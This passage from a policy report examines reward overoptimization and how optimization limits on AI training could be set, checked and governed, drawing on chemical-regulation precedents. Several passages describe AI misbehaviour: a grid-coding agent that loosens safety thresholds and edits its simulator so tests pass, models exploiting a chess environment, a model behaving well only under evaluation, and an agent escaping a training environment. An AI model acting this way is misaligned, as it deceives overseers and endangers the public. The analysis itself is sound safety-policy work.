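### Large errors under a KL limit

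*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors in the proxy reward. With such errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed, the best policies reach ever higher true quality as the developer loosens the penalty.

Suppose the probability of an error larger than x points is 1/x², whatever the output's true quality. Errors above 1,000 points then occur in one output in a million. Raising their share to 1% adds more than 10 points to the average proxy reward and takes only 0.08 nats. Errors above 100,000 points occur in one output in 10 billion. Raising their share to one in 10,000 also adds more than 10 points and takes about 0.001 nats. Neither change affects average true quality. If the error were normal with a standard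 deviation of one point, the same gain from error alone would take at least 50 nats.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed errors. They caution that heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications, so future rewards may behave differently.

A pass-or-fail test has a bounded score, so a very large error can only come from an extreme in true quality, for instance if a program passes every test but would delete a customer's database. When true quality is bounded too, a KL limit gives a guarantee. If both run from 0 to 1, Wahi's bound implies that optimization can change the proxy's average error by at most 2√(KL/2). This maximum is 0.2 at 0.02 nats and 1 at 0.5 nats. A maximum of 1 guarantees nothing for a proxy that was right on average before optimization, because its average error could never exceed 1 anyway. Even best-of-4 sampling uses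 up to 0.64 nats.

### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a flawed objective becomes more dangerous as the agent pursuing it becomes more competent. They study objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. The first is controlled by an untrained network and has no information about its environment or what people want, so it will probably fall over and lie there. The second is superintelligent and maximizes an arbitrary reward. It has detailed information about its environment and may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They set a threshold between the values of these two outcomes and call anything below it catastrophic.

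The paper gives the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout, which an incompetent agent would be unlikely to cause.

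Their main theorem says how much a proxy must reveal about the true reward for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold. The minimum, in bits, is

(1/p) · [ V log₂(V/u) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − u)) ].

V is the threshold. The value u is the average result of maximizing the best arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The probability p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The part in brackets grows with the information needed to identify a safe outcome. The formula divides by p because a given safe outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

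For example, if V = 0.5, u = 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the bracket is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, and the largest dataset in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues had 300,000 comparisons, or at most 300,000 bits. However, pretraining text contains far more than 4 billion bits and also reveals something about what people want. The theorem does not determine how much of that information reaches the proxy.

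Marklund and colleagues suggest a much larger requirement, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing one in full. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare, and nobody has measured how rare they are.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same value, which makes p the chance of reaching a group. If one group were as broad as "the grid works normally", a capable agent could nearly always reach it, so p would be close to 1 and dividing by it would make little difference. Their argument that p would still be tiny depends on assuming that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable.

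They then show that limiting the agent can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The limited agent maximizes

λ · average proxy reward − KL,

where the KL divergence is from a uniform mix of the best policies available without any information. This is the usual KL penalty with λ = 1/β. For any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that and a value of λ at which the agent beats the uninformed baseline. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others.

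This is possible because, when λ is close to zero, true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy reward and true quality across the starting policies. Any proxy with a positive covariance therefore helps at first. But the theorem only proves that a suitable proxy and λ exist. Developers cannot use it to find λ, predict the size of the gain or check whether their existing proxy is suitable.

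### What measured curves can test

The measured curves support the premise that a proxy can stop tracking true quality under optimization, and they suggest that the proxy's errors are sometimes linked to true quality. The legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* became much less accurate during training. If the errors had been independent of quality, selecting on the proxy could not have made the model worse than it was at the start. But training can damage a model in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

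Developers can sometimes predict where average quality will start to fall, because people can rate outputs even when they can't write down a formula for what they value. For example, the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues held for much larger searches than the ones they based it on. Developers may also be able to predict how much they can raise a limit if they collect more preference data. These forecasts become much less reliable when the proxy or training method changes.

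The curves show very little about the rarest errors. A search through 60,000 answers will usually miss an error that occurs once in a million. Testing the proxy's accuracy has the same weakness, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches, and one of the four possible settings causes a crash. A proxy can agree with people about the other three and still rate the crash highest. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so a proxy could pass a test that allows one disagreement in a million and still prefer a crash.

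Cross and colleagues prove that, for a continuous set of possible worlds, such a proxy exists however strict the test is, as long as the test allows some disagreement. They construct one by adding a narrow spike of reward at the worst possible state. They emphasize that they have not shown how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

No measured curve shows how the risk of losing control grows with optimization. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which capable models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, exploited flaws in a chess environment when they could not win legally, but those experiments did not vary the amount of training. The small models behind most of the measured curves could not have seriously resisted their developers.

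### Capping as a precaution

If nobody can locate the point where harm begins, a limit of 5 nats may leave a large safety margin or none. The argument by Maier and colleagues is not a reason to choose 5 nats over 0.5 or 50. Taken to its extreme, it supports a limit of zero, which would also prevent training that makes models safer.

The best formal support for a precautionary cap is Goldilocks' Law, which shows that some optimization can be better than either none or too much, but it doesn't determine where to set the cap. A developer with a safe reference policy and a stated tolerance for harm can calculate a cap on the likelihood ratio. That cap would also block both heavy-tailed examples above, since they make some outputs 10,000 and a million times more likely, respectively.

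A developer without a safe reference policy could cap a new run at the most optimization it has already studied closely in similar models, then raise the cap in small steps and test the model after each one. This would justify the cap only as a record of how far the evidence extends. The cap would offer little protection against a harm that the tests miss or one that appears suddenly between two steps.

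The case for limiting the model's capacity to prevent overoptimization is weaker, because the smallest model fared worst in the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues. A smaller model may still be easier to control after something has gone wrong.

### Stopping on outside evidence

A developer can also set a stopping rule instead of fixing the stopping point in advance. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for computing clusters that many customers share. The software ends a reinforcement learning run after two consecutive falls in a score that training does not optimize, and keeps the best checkpoint.

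They tested it on simulated workloads of 200 jobs, 80% of which were reinforcement learning runs against a reward model. In 60% of those runs, the outside score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the other 40% it kept rising, apart from noise.

| Stopping rule | Overoptimized runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in the outside score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
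| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |

As the last row illustrates, a single fixed stopping point cannot suit both runs that peak at different times and runs that never peak, even when its designers know roughly where the peaks are.

But these results all come from artificial training curves. They show that the rule can distinguish the two patterns the researchers built into their simulator, and Zhang and colleagues say it has not yet been tested on real training records. The rule is also sensitive to noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with a fall of 0.10 to 0.30 in the overoptimized runs, the rule caught only 69.6% of those runs and stopped 14.0% of healthy ones. Even if true quality is flat, any three noisy scores have a one-in-six chance of appearing in descending order.

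The rule saved more computing time when the checks were more frequent. The simulator normally checked the score after every 15% of a run, and the rule then saved about 10% of the planned computing time, because waiting for two falls used up much of the time left after the peak. Checking every 5% saved 24%, and checking every 30% saved less than 1%. A developer can choose the spacing of the checks and the number of falls required from measured noise, so these numbers are easier to justify than a KL limit based on an unknown breaking point.

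The outside score must also stay independent of training. Wahi points out that scoring new prompts with the same judge can reveal that a system has memorized particular cases, but may miss a bias that affects all the judge's scores. A second judge can reveal that bias, but may miss memorization if it scores the same prompts. Repeatedly choosing checkpoints by one evaluation also leaks information about it into development, so Wahi recommends keeping a final set that nobody has used.

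Wahi also describes a check for leaked answers. The developer adds a question whose official answer is deliberately wrong, so a system that reasons normally should fail it. If the system passes, the developer has reason to investigate whether it has access to the answer key.

The main weakness of a stopping rule is that it works only if the harm shows up in the score. If a model behaves well because it expects the evaluation to reward that, as o3 did in the honesty test, the score may never fall. A stopping rule also offers little protection against harm the developer cannot undo.

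### Repairing the reward

A developer can try to remove the errors that make optimization harmful, rather than limit the amount of optimization. The most direct way is a hard constraint. Wahi notes that an agent cannot cheat by copying stored answers if it cannot read them. Such a constraint works however long training lasts, but it blocks only the exploits that somebody has thought of. Marklund and colleagues similarly say that a developer can usually correct a particular failure in a reward once it is known, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

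An ensemble of reward models can catch some errors that nobody has identified. The developer scores each output with every model and gives less weight to outputs on which the models disagree. However, the models may share a fault, such as a preference for long answers, and repeatedly optimizing against the same ensemble can exploit it.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between reward models to decide where to apply a KL penalty when training image generators. It treats an image's score as suspect if the main reward ranks the image much higher within its batch than two other reward models do. It penalizes only the most suspect images, about 10% of the batch. It also updates the reference policy during training and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest.

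He et al. trained a model on two tasks, drawing legible text and following instructions about objects. The table compares its task scores with its scores on HPSv3, a model of people's image preferences that was not used in training.

| Training method | Text score | HPSv3 after text training | Object score | HPSv3 after object training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
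| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO's best result was on the text task, where it matched the task score of training without a penalty and slightly improved on the starting model's HPSv3 score. On the object task, it prevented most of the decline in HPSv3 but finished below the starting model.

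GARDO's main weakness is that it cannot flag an error that its two extra reward models share with the main one. He et al. also use both extra models to evaluate the results, so HPSv3 is a more independent check than either. As with DeepSeek's R1, the reference policy moves during training, so the model's total movement has no cap.

Between 600 and 1,400 steps of training with GARDO on the text task, the text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but the HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51, below the starting model's score. Image diversity and several other quality scores also fell slightly. A developer using GARDO would therefore still have to decide when to stop training.

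## Who should set the limit?

Whoever sets an optimization limit has to make choices that evidence cannot settle, such as how much harm to tolerate and what factor to use for a gap nobody has measured. In the earlier calculation with three guessed factors, dividing by 2 for each gap limited the developer to best-of-3, and dividing by 3 ruled out the proxy. A developer that has already paid for the reward model has a reason to prefer 2. Governments have assigned the same kind of choice for chemicals in three ways, all in use long enough to judge.

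### An agency derives the number

EPA created the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) in 1985, partly because its own offices were using different toxicity values for the same chemicals. IRIS assessors publish reference doses and cancer risk estimates, and the database covers more than 500 chemicals. Other EPA offices and state governments set the legal limits by combining these values with exposure data, cost data and legal requirements.

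This division reflects a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, usually called the Red Book. Its committee wanted agencies to distinguish risk assessment (estimating how harmful a chemical is) from risk management (deciding what to do about it). Otherwise, officials who had already made a decision might adjust the estimate to fit. However, the committee did not want to put the two tasks in separate organizations. It also recognized that assessors have to make assumptions that science cannot settle, such as whether a carcinogen has a threshold, and it recommended that agencies write down their default assumptions in advance. A default is harder to bend towards a convenient result when nobody knows yet which chemical it will affect. AI developers could easily do the same by fixing their uncertainty factors before a training run begins.

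IRIS gave many users one set of values, but it was very slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2008 that EPA had finished only two assessments in each of the previous two fiscal years. Of the 70 in progress, 48 had been under way for more than five years. Some delays led to further delays, because an assessment that waited long enough became outdated and needed new work. Reviews by the White House and other federal agencies added time, and some of those agencies could face cleanup costs if a value became stricter. EPA began to update its formaldehyde assessment in the late 1990s and finished in August 2024.

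The programme also depended on the agency's leaders. IRIS belonged to EPA's research office, which was separate from the offices that write regulations. In July 2025 EPA announced that it would close the research office. It moved some of the scientists to the office that regulates chemicals and others to a new office under the agency's head. In October ProPublica reported that only eight of 55 scientists who had worked on recent IRIS assessments were still there. In December the chemicals office proposed a new approach to formaldehyde. The IRIS assessment had assumed that any dose adds some cancer risk, whereas the proposal assumed that a level low enough to prevent irritation would also prevent cancer. Whatever the proposal's scientific merits, the office responsible for regulating formaldehyde was now choosing the assumption that determined how strict its rules had to be.

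### The firm derives it under official rules

Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, companies calculate the limits themselves. A company that makes or imports at least ten tonnes of a hazardous substance a year generally has to derive a "no-effect level", the exposure people should not exceed, and show that exposure stays below it. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) publishes guidance with default factors for the calculation, and a company may depart from them if it gives reasons.

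Those reasons can change the limit a lot. For a long-term rat study, the guidance normally calls for dividing the result by 100 to cover differences between rats and people and differences among people. ECETOC, a scientific body funded by the chemical industry, recommends factors that multiply to 20. A company that followed ECETOC would derive a limit five times higher from the same study.

Limits set by official committees also differ from those the guidance produces. In 2011 the toxicologists Linda Schenk and Gunnar Johanson applied the guidance to the studies behind existing EU workplace limits, which an expert committee had set case by case. The resulting safety margins were on average about six times the committee's, but ranged from 0.3 to 58 times. With Ulrika Deng, they later compared companies' registered values to Swedish workplace limits and again found large differences in both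 directions for individual substances. A company's number may therefore be far from the official one even if the company acted in good faith, though a company is also free to look for the argument that favours it.

ECHA does not approve a no-effect level when it accepts a registration. The law originally required it to check at least 5% of registrations, and the EU raised the minimum to 20% in 2020. ECHA has found important data missing in most of the registrations it checked, but it picks ones that look doubtful, so the rate for all registrations is probably lower.

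Companies need authorization to continue using some of the most hazardous substances, and ECHA's risk assessment committee calculates and publishes its own reference value before they apply. An applicant can use another number but has to explain the difference to the committee.

### The firm decides largely alone

American food law leaves the most discretion to the company. Since 1958, a new food additive has needed FDA approval unless qualified experts generally recognize it as safe for its intended use. A company can decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies for this exception, and it does not have to tell FDA. If it does notify FDA and FDA raises doubts, the company can withdraw the notice and may still sell the ingredient on its own judgment.

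Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 safety determinations that companies voluntarily sent to FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22% of them, an employee of a consulting firm made 13%, and a panel of experts chosen by the manufacturer or its consultants made the other 64%. In every case, the company picked the evaluator, directly or through its consultants. Companies chose to submit these determinations, so the ones they did not submit are unlikely to be more independent.

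Self-declaration has the advantage of speed, because a company can start selling an ingredient as soon as its own experts agree. But the regulator tends to learn of mistakes afterwards. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a lentil product that contained tara flour, a protein ingredient new to American food, and more than 130 went to hospital. FDA concluded in 2024 that tara flour did not meet the standard for the exception. In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed FDA to explore ending self-declaration, and by September the agency's regulatory plans included a proposal to make notification mandatory. Companies would still make the first judgment under such a rule, but they would have to report it to FDA.

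### What the EU lets AI developers choose

No agency derives optimization limits for AI. The nearest official rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice it published in July 2025. Developers of the most advanced models can choose to follow the code to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

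A developer that signs the Code has to choose trigger points at which it will run quick evaluations during development. The Code's examples include set times, amounts of training compute and stages of development. These are only examples, so a developer could also use KL divergence and test each time it grows by half. The developer has to describe and justify its trigger points, but the Code sets no minimum frequency for the evaluations.

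Under Commitment 4, which concerns acceptable risk, the developer normally defines measurable tiers for each serious risk, based on the model's capabilities and including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer may also consider the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Reward hacking and reward-seeking would count as propensities, but no developer has to include them.

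Under Measure 4.1, the developer then applies its criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The risk may change, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong. Testers may have failed to draw out the model's full abilities, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards may fail, for example because someone gets around them.

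This is much like a list of uncertainty factors with no numbers attached. Suppose two developers both decide that an agent may hack its tests in at most 1% of tasks. One stops training when it measures 0.9% and the other when it measures 0.2%. Their margins are about 1.1 and 5, and either could be "appropriate", as the Code puts it. A toxicologist who used 1.1 would have to explain the departure from a default of 10, but AI developers have no equivalent default.

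If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must take measures to make it acceptable before proceeding. This requirement applies to development as well as release, so in principle it could stop a training run.

The developer must give the EU's AI Office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and must later report how it justified its margins. The Office can question that reasoning, and under the AI Act it can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. But if the Office thinks a margin of 1.1 is too small, there is no official figure to replace it with.

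The arrangement is closest to REACH, but its guidance is weaker and a thorough check is probably more likely. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would be covered, while companies have registered more than 20,000 substances under REACH. The experts also urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to pay enough to attract top technical people. A small, expert office could read every developer's derivation, while ECHA cannot read every one it receives.

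### Auditors and assessors in the United States

The US government has chosen to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, an approach the vice president praised when the White House presented its accord with the industry, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord on September 29, 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes it as "morally binding" and says it leaves room for federal legislation later.

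*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports the first deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so each company will hire its auditor before either knows what the standards require. For an optimization limit, the standards matter more than the auditors. An auditor can check whether a company kept to a written limit, but there may be no written limit to check unless the standards require one.

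Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and stands to gain from stricter rules about who may provide it. The question is still fair, given how food companies have picked their own experts.

Some outside assessors already work inside the companies. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* reported that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo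 Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Such access may let an embedded assessor see checkpoints and training logs. These could show how far a model moved from its reference policy and whether quality had begun to fall, which outside testing cannot establish. By contrast, the access that the EU Code guarantees to independent evaluators for monitoring after release covers versions already on the market.

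Anthropic compares its METR assessors to bank examiners, who work inside large banks. But examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR can publish that a limit was too loose, but Anthropic decides whether to tighten it and whether to renew the arrangement.

### The argument over a shared number

If only one company accepts a strict limit, it may fall behind its competitors. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". This competitive disadvantage is the main reason Altman and Brockman gave for shared rules in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026.

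They proposed loosening limits on AI's abilities relative to people's over time, and requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They did not say who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits."

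They suggested using Pachocki's measure, perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the pretraining loss, which is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses even though this gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 with its models' losses and three objections. The first is that loss does not measure what models learn in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI created.

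| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss cap between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, a company could change its training at almost no cost to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. As a crude example, a company could submit a model that ignores its own prediction 20% of the time and guesses at random. Its loss would rise by about 0.22 nats per token, since −log 0.8 is 0.22, and the company could undo the change at any time.

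*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an even cruder trick: a very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that, but they would need to read the training code and data to find subtler tricks. They might also have to train the model further to draw out abilities the company had hidden. In some cases, such as a switch to a different training objective, it may be unclear whether the company is gaming the measure.

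Kaplan's third objection matters most for proxy rewards. If companies are barred from improving pretraining, they have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on capability could therefore make overoptimization more likely unless it came with a limit on proxy rewards. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues worry about this too, because a company that later broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up very quickly.

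Both sides would supplement any single number with other measurements or outside checks. Pachocki suggested limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity leaves out progress after pretraining. Kaplan supports sharing losses but would add a measure of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with embedded outsiders verifying the figures. Larsen and colleagues think even the simple perplexity cap would be worth adopting if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could improve the standard later. The dispute is therefore more about which measurements would remain reliable once companies had a reason to game them than about whether to have shared limits.

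A shared cap on KL divergence would face the same problem. Under a cap of 5 nats per run, a developer could split one run into four and take a new reference policy each time, as DeepSeek did when it reset its reference every 400 steps. Distance is the square root of KL, so if the four distances added up, KL would be 16 times as large and the final model could be 80 nats from where it started. Any common limit would therefore have to fix the reference policy, and someone other than the developer would have to be able to check it.

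### Dividing the decision

The argument for letting developers set the limit is that they know more and can act faster. They have the checkpoints and know when the reward has changed, which matters because a limit measured with one reward can be useless for the next, as Rosu and Wang's auditing model showed. An agency working at the pace of IRIS would publish its number long after the developer had retired the model. Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid ordinary overoptimization, since it makes their product worse. That incentive is weaker when users like the flaw, as they seemed to when OpenAI tested its sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

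Independence matters more when the harm falls on other people. The developer benefits from a longer run, while the public shares the risk that the model learns to deceive its graders. A company can also withdraw a limit it set for itself. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer after a year without needing anyone's consent, though it explained its reasons publicly and they may well have been good. A regulator could hold companies to the same units and tolerance, so that the careful ones would not fall behind. It could also require companies to pool their results, which may be the only practical way to get the dozens of comparable runs needed to calibrate an uncertainty factor.

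The decline of IRIS is the best argument against giving an agency sole responsibility for setting the limit. IRIS stayed independent only as long as its leaders wanted it to. An AI agency would also start with almost no data. If it published default factors today, it would have less evidence for them than FDA's toxicologists had for theirs in 1954.

For severe harms, a mixed arrangement looks strongest, with the work divided roughly as in the authorization part of REACH. A public body would decide how much harm is tolerable, because that is a judgment about other people's safety and needs no access to training logs. It would also set the units and the reference policy. The developer would derive the limit before the run and could use its own measurements in place of any default. Embedded assessors would check the derivation against the logs and report to the public body as well as to the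 company, which would remove the main weakness of the current arrangements. No official would have to approve each run, so the process need not be slow. If only average quality is at stake, the developer can reasonably decide alone.

The public body would still have to set some defaults with little evidence, and it should probably make them strict. A developer who finds a default too strict can run an experiment to justify a looser one, and everyone learns the result. With no default, or a lenient one, a developer has little reason to look for harm, because finding it would most likely lead to a tighter limit.

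## What should developers have to write down?

An outside assessor can check an optimization limit only if the developer has written down how it arrived at the number. Toxicologists already publish such records. EPA's *IRIS Toxicological Review of Perfluorohexanoic Acid and Related Salts* (2023) derives a reference dose for PFHxA, a long-lasting chemical that forms when certain stain-resistant coatings break down, and includes enough of the working for a reader to repeat the calculation.

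### A limit that a reader can recompute

EPA lists each effect it considered, whether it used that effect to calculate a limit, and why. For example, it did not use increased liver weight in rats because enlarged liver cells were a more sensitive sign of harm. It chose lower birth weight in rat pups as the critical effect. The pups' mothers had received up to 500 mg/kg of the chemical's sodium salt every day. EPA fitted a curve to the pups' weights to estimate the dose that reduced them by 5%, and used the lower bound of that estimate, 10.62 mg/kg/day.

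People clear PFHxA from their bodies far more slowly than female rats do, so EPA multiplied this dose by the ratio of the two clearance rates, 0.0048. It multiplied by 0.935 to convert the salt to the acid, and divided by a total uncertainty factor of 100:

10.62 × 0.0048 × 0.935 / 100 = 0.00048.

EPA rounds this to 0.0005 mg/kg/day. It also gives a reason for each factor, including those it set at 1.

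| Gap in the evidence | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rats to people | 3 | The clearance ratio covers only part of the difference |
| Differences among people | 10 | No data on how people's responses to PFHxA vary |
| Short study to lifelong exposure | 1 | For this effect, exposure during development matters more |
| LOAEL to NOAEL | 1 | The calculation starts from a benchmark dose |
| Missing types of study | 3 | No studies of, for instance, effects on the developing brain |

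(By convention a factor of 3 stands for the square root of 10, so two of them make 10.)

This much detail lets a reader catch mistakes. For another effect, the death of liver cells, EPA lists factors that multiply to 100 but divides by 300. Dividing by 100 would raise the candidate limit for that effect from 0.0005 to 0.0014. The mistake does not change the final limit, which is based on the pups.

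EPA's explanation of the options it rejected is just as useful to critics, because anyone who thinks the limit is too strict can see which step to challenge. The agency considered estimating human clearance from the trend across mice, rats and monkeys, which would have made the ratio 0.36 instead of 0.0048 and the limit 75 times higher. EPA explains that this estimate makes sense only if PFHxA spreads into human tissues roughly a hundred times more than into those of rats or monkeys, and that people clear three related chemicals much more slowly than rats do.

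Luz and colleagues (2019), in *Perfluorohexanoic acid toxicity, part I*, derived a reference dose for PFHxA of 0.25 mg/kg/day, 500 times EPA's. They concluded that possible kidney effects were the main concern and that PFHxA does not selectively harm development. EPA judged the kidney evidence inadequate and based its reference dose on developmental effects. Because both groups published their reasoning, readers can see that they disagree about which harm matters as well as how cautious to be.

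EPA rates its confidence in the limit as medium. It has high confidence in the rat study, but only medium confidence in the wider evidence and in the calculation.

The dates matter too. EPA published the methods for its *Toxicological Review of Perfluorohexanoic Acid (PFHxA) and Related Salts* (2023) in November 2019, according to the assessment's web page, more than two years before it released a draft for public comment and peer review. It published other federal agencies' comments along with the final version. It also keeps a dated log of changes to each chemical's entry, which anyone can search through its *Advanced Search*. The log shows, for example, that EPA revised its confidence levels for acetone in March 1988.

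A long document can still leave out important choices. The National Research Council's *Review of EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) Process* (2014) found that EPA's sample modelling output had some parameters set to default values without explanation. It also questioned how EPA chose among curves that fitted the data. If their lower bounds were more than threefold apart, EPA used the lowest. The lowest bound may be an outlier, and a rule that favours low bounds can favour the smallest study, even if it seems cautious.

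Rafailov and colleagues found that two formulas fitted their overoptimization data about equally well. When this happens, a developer should write down where quality peaks under each formula, not only under the one it prefers.

### What AI rules ask for

The closest legal equivalent is the EU AI Act's *Annex XI*, which lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep. A developer must describe its key design choices, including the rationale and assumptions, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". It could reasonably list its reward signals and KL penalty and explain how it chose them. But the Annex requires information only as appropriate to the model's size and risk, and a developer might write only that it trained the model to be helpful and harmless. Regulators can request the document, but the public has no right to see it.

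Developers of the most advanced models who sign the European Commission's Code of Practice must also send the AI Office a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. They may redact only what national security law requires. The report describes the training method in general terms and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion, and how the developer decided to proceed. The developer must update the report if, for instance, further training materially changes what the model tends to do, and must include a changelog with each update.

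The Code could indirectly require a developer to cover an optimization limit in the report. Every signatory has to assess the risk of losing control of its model, and the Code lists deception and misalignment as possible causes. A developer that relied on a limit to keep this risk acceptable would have to explain the limit, but a developer without one would not have to explain why it had none.

American state laws cover even less of the training process. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers replaced much of New York's text with California's language, and that the two laws apply to the same models. The threshold is 10^26 training operations. Anthropic says most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer,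 so they may fall outside both laws.

The RAISE Act requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026) lists the release date, supported languages and types of output among the report's contents. The largest developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing risk, as Davis Polk (2026) explains. These requirements cover the finished model and its most catastrophic risks, not the rewards used to train it.

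Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law gives rulemaking power to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. That office may later require more of developers. For now, the two state laws and the EU's rules don't require developers to set or justify an optimization limit.

Voluntary disclosure isn't enough. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared what companies had published about how their models should behave. OpenAI had a specification of about 28,000 words. Anthropic had a short set of principles from 2023, which it replaced with a much fuller document in January 2026. The institute found no detailed specification from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

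A specification describes what the developer wants, which helps define true quality, but it need not include anything about the proxy. OpenAI had the longest specification but published no step count or reward weights for the GPT-4o update that flattered users. DeepSeek published its 400-step cap on preference rewards without having a detailed specification.

A broader measure suggests that disclosure is getting worse. Companies averaged 58 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The Stanford-led group that compiles the index changed some questions and added new companies between the two years, so the scores may exaggerate the decline.

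### Reward Reports

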